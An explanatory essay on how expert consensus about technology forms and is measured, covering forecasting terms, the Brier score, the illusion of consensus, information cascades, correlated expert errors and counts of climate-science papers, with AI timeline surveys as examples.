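# Expert Consensus on Technological Progress: How It Forms, How It Is Measured, and Why Informal Impressions of It Forecast Poorly

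## What counts as a consensus and what counts as a forecast

Expert consensus on a technology is agreement among people who know the field about what the technology can do, or about when it will arrive. Journalists cite it, companies cite it to investors, and governments cite it in policy papers, often in a single loose sentence such as "there is an emerging consensus that commercial fusion power is decades away". To judge whether that sentence is true, a reader needs to know which experts it refers to, how the speaker knows what they think, exactly what they agree on, and what probability they put on it, by what date.

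People who plan, fund and regulate technology act on sentences like this one. An electricity planner who hears "decades" orders power stations that will still be running when fusion might arrive. A research funder may take the same word as a reason to spend more now, or to stop. A regulator may put off safety rules that take ten years to write. The planner needs a date and a price, and the regulator needs the earliest date that has a serious chance of being right, but "decades away" provides none of these. The wording can also change the decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 wargames about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work at least as well as people. The players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they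 had. Language models drafted most of that report, which comes from the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. A lack of consensus doesn't make it safe to wait, either. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argues that if 30% of experts say a plane will explode and 70% say it won't, the split is no reason to ignore the danger.

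### Consensus and its neighbours

A consensus is agreement on a stated proposition by a large majority of a defined group of experts. How large the majority must be is disputed. *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller's survey of the philosophical debate, describes one view on which any dissent among the experts rules out a consensus. Miller rejects this view because someone will always dissent in a large enough community. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, but textbooks, treatment and research all assume that it does, and Miller counts this as a consensus.

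Researchers who measure consensus have not settled on how much agreement it requires. Many use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 such studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of the panel in agreement. The percentage who agree depends on the response scale as well as on the panel. In one experiment they describe, a 75% threshold produced the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point scale, partly because different numbers of points counted as agreement. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a narrative review, cites an earlier count in which roughly 26% of Delphi studies did not define consensus at all. It also distinguishes experts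 agreeing with a statement from experts merely agreeing with one another, as when a whole panel ticks "unsure".

Three other things often pass for consensus. A majority view needs only more than half of the experts, so if 55 in 100 expect a working fusion plant by 2050, that is a majority view even though 45 do not share it. An official position is what an organisation has decided to say, and its members may privately disagree. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* cites an example from the philosopher John Beatty. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, which leading geneticists had drafted as a united statement. The report hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. Conventional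 wisdom among journalists or investors may match what experts think, but it is the opinion of a different group, which mostly learns about the technology second-hand.

A perceived consensus is what an observer believes the experts agree on, whether or not anyone has surveyed them. An informal consensus judgement is a statement of that belief, based on reading, conversation and media. The fusion sentence is an informal consensus judgement. It may well be right, but a listener cannot tell whether the speaker has read a survey or talked to two physicists.

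Experts also form a perceived consensus about their colleagues' views. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about when machines would outperform people at every task. They asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. Yet the dates in the survey ranged from the next few years to centuries away. Many of the 44% were no doubt correct, since anyone near the middle is close to the typical view, but the answers suggest that experts can perceive a wide spread of opinion in their field as fairly narrow.

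The choice of experts matters at least as much as how their answers are counted. 80,000 Hours compares five groups by the year in which each gives AGI a 25% chance of having arrived. That year was 2026 for leaders of AI companies in January 2025, about 2032 for published AI researchers in 2023, and 2047 for 33 people with excellent records at forecasting political events in 2022. Some of the gap comes from when the groups answered and how they defined AGI. Some comes from who is in each group, since company leaders see unreleased systems and also have money to raise. A speaker could truthfully report the view of any one of these groups as "what the experts think".

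### Four claims that sound alike

"Decades away" can stand for at least four different claims about a technology:

- It is impossible in principle: no design could ever work.
- It is not feasible soon: somebody may build it one day, but nobody will manage it by the date in question.
- It is not affordable: engineers can build it, at a price few buyers will pay.
- It will not see wide use: it works and the price is tolerable, but customers, regulators or existing equipment stand in the way.

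Strictly, feasibility means only that a technology can be built. When it will be built, how much it will cost, and how many people will use it are separate questions. A technology may be feasible even if it is too expensive or few people use it.

Suppose ten engineers meet to discuss a machine that picks strawberries as well as a trained worker. All ten agree that it is possible, and nine expect a working prototype within five years. They split evenly on whether it will cost less than human pickers by 2040, and their estimates of the share of farms using it in 2045 range from 5% to 60%. One reporter writes that engineers agree robot pickers are five years away. Another writes that experts are deeply divided over robot pickers. Both reports are accurate, but a farmer deciding whether to build housing for seasonal workers would draw opposite conclusions from them.

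Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it begins to have large effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. The gap between adoption and large effects can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the delay for AI may not be as long.

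Careful wording does not always keep forecasts of feasibility separate from forecasts of adoption. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and in their questions about single tasks they defined "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The chance that machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, did not reach 50% until 2116. One explanation the researchers consider is that some people answered the question about occupations as if it were about adoption.

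### The parts of a forecast

A forecast attaches a probability, or a range, to a defined event or quantity by a stated date, so that people can later check it. "Fusion is decades away" gives no probability, defined event or stated date. A forecast on the same subject might be that there is a 20% chance that, by 31 December 2045, a fusion plant will have supplied at least 100 megawatts to a public grid for 30 days in a row, according to the grid operator's records. The 100-megawatt threshold, the 30-day requirement and the choice of records are its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event happened.

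Without these parts, a prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context, and that forecasters whose predictions seem to be failing often say the event will still happen eventually. "Decades away" sets no deadline, so a forecaster who uses the phrase can make that defence indefinitely.

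Vague words also mislead people who are trying to understand one another. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Before the 1961 American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, the joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better odds. The general who wrote the report later said that its writers had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

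One remedy is to define the words as probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) does this for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In the panel's reports, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%, and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10%. These bands are still wide, and the guidance recommends giving a numerical range instead where the evidence supports one.

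Precise resolution criteria must describe something an outsider can verify, which is often narrower than what people care about. In February 2026, the average forecast for an AGI question on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 50% chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours considers the question's definition of AGI too strict in one respect, because it requires general robotic skills, and too loose in another, because it requires neither long independent work nor new scientific insight. A system could meet the criteria and still be unable to do most remote office jobs, so the forecast is about a slightly different event from the one most readers have in mind.

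### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts of a date usually come as percentiles. The 10th percentile is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened, and the 50th percentile, or median, is the year by which that chance reaches 50%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast for machines beating people at every task had a 10th percentile of 2027 and a median of 2047. A headline such as "Experts expect it in 2047" omits the 10th percentile, which might matter more to a cautious regulator.

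The word "median" also describes the middle answer in a group. If five experts name 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2150, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2063. The one extreme answer, 2150, raises the mean by more than twenty years.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 20% if the events they gave a 20% chance happen about one time in five. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. A fair test needs many forecasts that have already come due, and very few predictions about technology decades ahead have done so.

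The Brier score does give a mark to each forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25 without providing any information. The meteorologist Brier introduced the measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, counting both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double the version above for yes-or-no questions. Scores from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

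Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. Under his score, where lower is better, someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect an average of 0.21 by saying 70%. Saying 100% to sound confident raises that to 0.30, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

His rain example also shows the difference between good calibration and useful forecasting. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster who says 90% on the wet days and 10% on the dry ones is slightly underconfident, and so less well calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.01.

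Scores like these can identify people who forecast well. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments on hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. One team, the Good Judgment Project, put the top 2% of its volunteers each year into elite groups and called them superforecasters. The word now covers anyone selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Some of the experts the project consulted predicted that the winners had been lucky and would slip back towards the average, but according to Mellers and colleagues, they stayed accurate year after year. It is less clear whether the skill carries over to technology. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, finds limited evidence that it extends to technical subjects or to long-range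 questions.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how similar people's opinions are, and accuracy is how close those opinions come to what happens. Anyone can measure agreement today by asking people, but accuracy can't be measured until the outcome is known. For example, five experts might give a new kind of reactor an 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12% chance of working by 2035, while five others give it 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90%. The first group agrees closely and the second hardly at all. If the reactor works by then, the first group's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.81 and the second's is 0.20. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.01 and 0.40. The first group's agreement is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which score the group will get.

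People also confuse agreement with certainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, observed that business commentators call the average of any economic survey "the consensus", even when the forecasts are widely scattered or fall into two clumps. If half a panel says 2030 and the other half says 2070, the "consensus" is 2050, which nobody on the panel predicted. Forecasters can also agree and still be uncertain. Three of them may all name 2045 as their best guess while each thinks that any year from 2030 to 2100 is plausible. A report that prints only their best guesses makes them look certain.

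Agreement can still be evidence, depending on how it came about. Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when the experts share the same standards of evidence, when several different lines of evidence seem to point the same way, and when the people who agree are socially diverse enough that a common interest or bias would not explain their agreement. The climate panel's guidance uses separate scales for the evidence behind a finding (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement on it (low, medium or high), so a chapter can report high agreement on limited evidence.

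## How an impression of agreement forms

People who judge informally what experts agree on rely on the articles, talks and conversations they happened to come across. Some of the experts in that sample may have copied their opinions from others or kept their real ones to themselves. Psychologists and economists have studied how such samples mislead people, mostly by testing students and online volunteers and only occasionally scientists.

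### Who speaks

Suppose an energy official wants to know whether fusion researchers expect a commercial plant by 2045. Of the field's 100 researchers, 26 do. Ten of the 100 make 80% of all public statements, and eight of those ten are optimists. Of the other 90, 18 are optimists. About 68% of the statements the official comes across will then be optimistic. The official could read all of them carefully and still conclude that most researchers expect a plant by 2045, when only about a quarter do.

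Public talk can be this lopsided. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, an author who writes about such illusions said that 10% of Twitter users produce 80% of its content, and that these users tend toward extreme views on almost every social issue. Some experts also speak publicly more than others, for different reasons. Founders give interviews because they need investors. Conference organisers invite senior people, who may have built their careers on one approach. Reporters go back to sources who answer the phone and talk in short sentences. The leaders of AI companies, who expected artificial general intelligence years earlier than published AI researchers did, also appear in newspapers much more often.

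Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared media coverage of 386 prominent people who reject mainstream climate science with coverage of 386 leading climate scientists, using about 100,000 English-language articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles. The gap was only 1% in mainstream outlets, so a reader's impression depended heavily on which outlets they read. Even equal coverage would make climate scientists seem to agree less than they do, since very few of them are contrarians. In this case dissenters got more coverage, which would have made the agreement look weaker still.

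Formal statements have a similar problem. A researcher's blog post, *Consensus* (2025), describes a large group of psychologists who issued a consensus statement on social media and mental health. Several of the scholars the blogger respects most in the field seem to have stayed out or dropped out, at least two of them because they did not trust the process. Readers of such a statement can see who signed it but cannot easily see who left. This is one blogger's account of a handful of people, so it does not show how often this happens.

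### One voice, heard three times

Even an observer who hears a fair selection of experts may lose track of how many there were. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, ran six experiments on this with American university students. In one, 177 students read comments that supposedly came from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners discussing whether to preserve open land. Students who read one comment from one man estimated, on average, that 57% of the state's homeowners supported the policy. The average estimate was 66% among students who read three comments from that man, and 72% among those who read the same three comments from three different men.

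Weaver and colleagues summarise their results by saying that one person's repetition has 90% of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare the raw ratings, which were already well above zero after a single comment. Compared with a single comment, Jim's repetition raised the rating by 9 points in this experiment and the three men raised it by 15. Jim alone therefore had about 60% of their effect, which is still large for one person repeating himself.

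The result held among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so forgetting does not explain it. The effect also doesn't depend on readers assuming that Jim kept talking because he sensed support. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party, and some saw two extra copies of it, as if the software had made a mistake. Those who saw the copies put support for the writer's view at 44%, against 38% for those who saw the email once. Weaver and colleagues think the cause is familiarity, because an opinion that comes to mind easily seems widely held, and people don't fully correct for having heard it from one person.

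People who know a group's position are less likely to mistake repetition for wider agreement, but this advantage can disappear within minutes. When 110 Harvard students read one party member arguing for a more moderate line on abortion, repetition raised their estimate of support from 43% to 63% in an invented Belgian party but made no significant difference in the Republican Party, whose position they already knew. Princeton students knew that their campus opposed professional schools, but the effect returned after they spent five minutes reading an unrelated science article. An official assessing a new technology is more like the students judging the Belgian party, since outsiders seldom know beforehand what the technology's specialists think. Weaver and colleagues tested only students judging groups of strangers, so their results apply more directly to the official than to a physicist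 judging other physicists.

### Ten articles and one source

Repetition is harder to spot when the same claim appears under different names. Ten newspapers may report that fusion will arrive by 2040 because one company said so in a press release. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether readers notice. They ran five experiments, each with 240 American adults recruited online. In the first, a third of the participants read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it would not. Another third read the same arguments, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The rest read one article on each side.

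People who had read four experts were 15 points more confident of improvement, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had read one article on each side. People who had read one expert four times were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant, although participants in all the groups could identify the experts fairly well afterwards.

Yousif and colleagues then tried to make the illusion go away. They replaced the journalists with students writing essays, who could not have checked the claims, and the gap between four sources and one was a single point. They made participants recall the sources before giving a rating, and the gap was 3 points, although an analysis without the most extreme answers suggested some discounting. In a further experiment they asked beforehand which kind of agreement was more believable. Half of the participants chose separate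 sources, a third thought it made no difference, and 16% preferred a shared source. Even those who had chosen separate sources then rated the two kinds about equally. (The gap was 6 points in this smaller group, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.)

The illusion mostly disappeared when the claim was that a bear had appeared at a high school. Several reports from one student witness raised confidence by only 4 points, while reports from several student witnesses raised it by 23. People seem to recognize that repeating one eyewitness's account adds little evidence. They are worse at this when a claim depends on interpreting data, as claims about the future of a technology usually do.

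Later research has found a limit to the effect. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed volunteers mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. Everyone first saw one post on each side, then three batches of three posts that all took the same side. Some people saw a different expert quoted in each new post, while others saw the same expert quoted every time. The two groups were about equally confident after the first batch, but confidence then kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. Yousif and colleagues had shown participants only four articles on the majority side, too few for the difference to appear. The pattern held in two experiments, with final samples of 132 and 146 people.

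People also differ in how much they care whether agreement is independent. For *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims, and most were insensitive to whether the people who agreed had used separate sources. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent agreement. Some of the rest may have been reasoning sensibly. When Connor Desai's team earlier asked participants to explain their ratings, they often said that an expert cited by many outlets must be especially credible. This is a fair guess if journalists each look for the best expert, but a poor one if they copy each other's articles, and readers usually can't tell which has happened.

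### Where the observer stands

The colleagues an insider can ask are not a random sample of the field, though asking them is still an advantage over relying on newspapers. Well-connected people are colleagues of many others, so their opinions are counted many times. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, showed that this overcounting can make a rare opinion look common to most people in a network, and named the effect the majority illusion.

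A hypothetical field of 15 researchers shows how an impression of agreement can form. Three are well known and expect fusion by 2045. The other twelve are less well known and don't expect it by then. Each of the twelve knows two of the well-known three and one other member of the twelve. The well-known three know each other, and each also knows eight of the twelve.

| | How many | Contacts each | Contacts who expect fusion by 2045 |
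|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known researchers | 3 | 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Other researchers | 12 | 3 | 2 of 3 |

Only 20% of the field expects fusion by 2045, yet 12 of the 15 researchers find that most of the people they know hold that view. The three famous optimists see the true proportion. If three of the ordinary researchers held the view instead, and every friendship stayed the same, nobody would see it as the majority view. The illusion arises only when some people have far more contacts than others and those people hold the unusual opinion.

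An impression of agreement can also turn into real agreement. Suppose each researcher adopts the view that most of their contacts hold. In the network with three famous optimists, the other twelve researchers all become optimists in one step, whereas in the network with three ordinary optimists, no one else ever becomes one.

Lerman and colleagues found the same pattern in larger simulated networks. In networks of 10,000 people with a few very well-connected members, an opinion held by 5% could look like the majority view to 60% to 80% of people. They also studied three real networks. The illusion was strongest in a network of political blogs and weakest in a network of high-energy physicists who had written papers together, partly because well-connected physicists tend to work with each other and so are less often an ordinary researcher's main contact.

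The physicists' friendships were real, but Lerman and colleagues assigned their opinions by computer and chose how strongly those opinions correlated with popularity. They therefore showed that a scientific network could produce the illusion, but left open whether any scientific opinion has spread this way. In *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) proved that if opinions are scattered at random, the chance that most people are under the illusion goes to zero as the network grows. When opinions depend on the number of contacts and the network has a realistic share of hubs, the chance can go to one. So the likelihood of the illusion for a given technology depends heavily on whether the famous researchers are more optimistic or more pessimistic than the rest.

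### Copying

Experts can also take their opinions from one another, and then an accurate count of those opinions is still misleading. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this copying can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly and has no wish to conform.

In their model, people choose one after another. Suppose researchers are deciding whether to back a new reactor design. The design works, but at the outset they give it an even chance. Each researcher runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not their test results.

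Ada goes first and follows her test, so she backs the design with probability 0.7. Ben can infer Ada's result from her choice. If his own test agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is exactly balanced, and he tosses a coin. There are three possible outcomes after two people:

- Both back the design: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595
- Both reject it: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195
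- They split: 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.21

Chloe decides next. If Ada and Ben both backed the design, she works out how likely it is to succeed. They would both do so with probability 0.595 if the design works and 0.195 if it doesn't, so the chance that it works is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. A negative result from Chloe's own test would lower that to about 57%, which is still better than even, so she backs the design whatever her test shows.

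This is an information cascade, in which people act the same way regardless of their private evidence. Because Chloe's choice doesn't depend on her test, Dan learns nothing from it. He faces the same situation she did and also backs the design, as does everyone after him. If Ada and Ben had both rejected the design, everyone after them would have rejected it by the same reasoning. If one had backed it and the other had rejected it, their evidence would have cancelled out and Chloe would have been in Ada's position.

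Each pair of researchers therefore either starts a cascade or leaves the next pair to start afresh. A wrong cascade begins at the first pair with probability 0.195, at the second with probability 0.21 × 0.195, and so on. The sum is

0.195 / (1 − 0.21) = 0.247

so the field locks into the wrong choice about 25% of the time. It also locks in quickly. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is about 0.04%.

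| Accuracy of each private test | One researcher alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% |

A thousand researchers in a cascade are only slightly more reliable than one researcher working alone. If just eleven researchers had voted in secret based on their own tests, the majority would have been wrong about 8% of the time. The information needed for a better decision exists in the field, but researchers stop revealing it once they start following others.

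Cascades are also fragile, for the same reason. However many people have joined, the cascade rests on the evidence of the first few, so one modest piece of public news can make the next person rely on their own test again. When Bikhchandani and colleagues worked through the case of 75% accuracy, the chance of ending up with the right choice was 81% without any public news and 98% when an average of ten new pieces of evidence became public over a thousand decisions.

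People can escape a cascade if they see each other's evidence as well as each other's choices. In a later survey of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that people then eventually settle on the correct choice. They still end up behaving alike, but their agreement is now evidence that the choice is correct. Scientists publish data and methods, so a field with plenty of experiments should be less prone to cascades. Forecasts are more prone to them, because an expert who says "not before 2050" on a panel reveals a choice but often little of the reasoning, and no experiment will settle the matter for years.

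Cascades form in the laboratory, but they are less lasting than theory predicts. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, gave students private draws from an urn and had them guess in turn which urn it was. Cascades appeared in about three-quarters of the rounds where they were possible. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, ran much longer sequences, of up to 40 guesses. Cascades repeatedly collapsed and formed again, and when one reversed, it more often moved from the wrong answer to the right one. Some people trust their own evidence more than they should according to the theory, and when they guess against the cascade, everyone after them learns something. Richardson (2025) describes the evidence on whether people guard against cascades as mixed.

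The 2021 survey cites an experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which even financial professionals followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. The experimenters, Alevy, Haigh and List, also found that these professionals judged the quality of public information better than students did, so expertise gave some protection against this error.

There is suggestive evidence that doctors copy one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children for decades without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others had three times that rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Local copying would produce a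 pattern like this, but so might local training, and the records do not show what each surgeon privately believed. Bikhchandani and colleagues also argue, without offering data, that few physicists can check the evidence for every major scientific theory, so they have to accept some of their colleagues' verdicts. The reputation of a theory's early supporters is then likely to affect how widely it spreads.

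### Silence

Experts can also have independent opinions but keep them private. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. His *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) applies the idea mainly to politics, including the communist governments of Eastern Europe. They looked secure until 1989, when people who had kept quiet spoke up once others did, and the governments fell within months of each other.

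Suppose seven of the ten fusion researchers at a workshop privately doubt the official timetable, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. Two of them are waiting for one other person to speak, and the remaining five are waiting for two, three, four, five and six people respectively. Nobody will go first, so nobody speaks, and a visitor reports that the field supports the timetable. If one of the two who were waiting for a single person becomes willing to speak alone, the other joins in. That is enough for the researcher who was waiting for two, and soon all seven have spoken. The visitor would then report a dramatic change of opinion, although nobody's opinion of the timetable has changed.

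Such silence can cause pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most of the others accept it. Prentice and Miller (1993) found it among Princeton students, who on average thought other students were more comfortable with drinking on campus than they themselves were. By keeping quiet about their discomfort, students made each other feel alone in it.

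A scientist has practical reasons to keep an unusual prediction quiet. Someone who predicts that a technology will arrive in 2035, when colleagues say 2060, will wait years to be proved right and may meanwhile look naive to the people who review grants and decide on promotions. Predicting 2060 is safer because, if it is wrong, colleagues will have made the same mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers similarly copy earlier managers to protect their reputation for ability. A young researcher or a founder who needs attention can have the opposite incentive, since a bold date may be the easiest way to get it.

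Accusations of bias make dissent riskier. *How consensus can undermine science*, an opinion article in Freethink, quotes a former president of the International Society for Research on Aggression on the dispute over violent media. He hoped that an official task force would separate "the true experts" from "the industry apologists". A researcher who doubts the evidence might reasonably stay out of the dispute, though the article does not measure how many did.

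In one documented case, geneticists in 1956 hid their disagreements about radiation doses, more for strategic reasons than out of fear. Surveys of scientists tend to measure something slightly different. Grace and colleagues, for instance, asked AI researchers how far their views differed from the typical researcher's, but not whether they were holding back. Anonymous questionnaires can reveal opinions that scientists keep private at a conference, but an observer there hears only the public ones.

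### How many opinions are there?

When experts rely on the same sources or copy one another, a hundred of them may hold far fewer than a hundred independent opinions, and there is a formula for how many.

Suppose each of *n* experts estimates the year in which fusion will arrive. Each estimate is off by some amount, and the typical size of the error is the same for everyone. If the errors are independent, averaging cancels them out, and the variance of the average (the usual measure of its spread) is the variance of one expert's error divided by *n*. If the errors are correlated, with the same correlation *r* between any two experts, averaging cancels only part of them. The variance of the average is then the variance of one expert's error multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate is

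effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.3, their combined forecast is about as informative as that of 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this limit for combining expert forecasts, and survey statisticians use the same formula for interviews with several people from one household or village.

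| Experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number of experts cannot exceed 1/*r*, however large the panel. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 experts to 100 adds the equivalent of about half an independent expert, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing. If each expert's estimate is typically off by 10 years, the average of 100 independent experts would be off by about 1 year, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would be off by about 5.5 years. Yousif's four articles with one expert behind them are the extreme case, because their errors are perfectly correlated and their effective number is 4 / (1 + 3 × 1) = 1.

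Experts can make correlated errors without copying each other or feeling pressure to agree. Fusion engineers may all use the same published cost figures, or may have learned the same professor's view of which designs are promising. If the figures are too low, every forecast based on them will be too early, and the engineers will agree more closely because they used the same figures.

The formula concerns correlated errors, which are different from correlated opinions. A hundred chemists asked for the boiling point of ethanol will all say about 78°C. Most have never measured it and learned it from the same few reference books, so their consensus is badly contaminated by the standards of the experiments above. It is still correct, because someone measured the boiling point carefully and anyone who doubts the figure can measure it again. The same is true of the shape of the earth, which Bikhchandani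 and colleagues use as their example of a belief that most people take on trust. Shared evidence makes opinions alike whether the evidence is good or bad, so you can't tell from the agreement alone how good the evidence is.

For a technology that nobody has built, *r* is also hard to estimate. Experts' errors can't be seen until the forecast date arrives, so *r* has to be estimated from their record on earlier questions, if they have one, or from a judgement about how much of their information they share. The formula is also simplified in using the same correlation for every pair of experts. Engineers from one laboratory will share more errors with each other than with a group abroad that uses a different design, so ten opinions from ten laboratories may be more informative than a hundred from one.

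## Ways of tracking what experts think

Instead of relying on a handful of conversations, an observer can count expert opinions. Researchers have counted the opinions expressed in published papers, inferred them from citations between papers, and surveyed scientists directly. Expert panels and signatories of public statements also declare what a field thinks, usually without counting the opinions of people who didn't take part. Many of the lessons about these methods come from climate science, because the level of agreement there mattered politically and critics checked the calculations.

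### Counting papers

In 2004, some American politicians and companies were saying that climate scientists disagreed about whether people were warming the planet. That year the historian of science Naomi Oreskes published an essay in *Science* that classified the abstracts of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003. She counted 75% of the papers as accepting the consensus, at least implicitly, because they endorsed the human cause outright, studied the impacts of climate change or studied ways to limit it. The other 25% dealt with research methods or ancient climates and took no position. None of the papers rejected the human cause.

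The essay gave her search phrase as "climate change", which *Science* later corrected to "global climate change" in its *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). The extra word greatly narrows the search. For 1991 to 2011, one database held 43,548 papers matching "climate change" but fewer than 13,000 matching either "global climate change" or "global warming".

John Cook, who founded a website that rebuts climate denial, and his colleagues repeated the exercise on this second pool in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Volunteers from the website rated 11,944 abstracts without seeing who wrote them or where they appeared. The scale ran from 1, for a paper stating that people cause most of the recent warming, to 7, for a paper stating that they cause less than half of it, with 4 meaning no position. Two volunteers rated each abstract,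 and they disagreed at first about 33%. After comparing ratings they still disagreed about 16%, and a third person settled those.

The ratings came out as 3,896 endorsements, 78 rejections, 40 abstracts that called the cause uncertain and 7,930 that took no position. Those four numbers support at least three percentages:

| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements among all papers | 3,896 / 11,944 | 32.6% |
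| Endorsements among papers that take a position | 3,896 / 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Papers that do not reject the human cause | 11,866 / 11,944 | 99.3% |

Cook's team chose the second, which became famous as "the 97%". Their rules for implicit agreement were also stricter than Oreskes's. They did not assume that a paper on the impacts of warming accepts that people cause it, so when they rated almost the same papers she had used, they found that 28% endorsed the human cause, compared with her 75%. Neither Cook's team nor Oreskes found any paper in that set that rejected it.

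### Papers that take no position

Two-thirds of the climate abstracts took no position, so the result depends on how they are counted. The geologist James Powell argued that they belong with the majority. Few geology papers explicitly endorse plate tectonics, because geologists stopped arguing about it long ago, so a count of endorsements would miss one of the firmest agreements in science. Powell counted only rejections and put the climate consensus at 99.99%.

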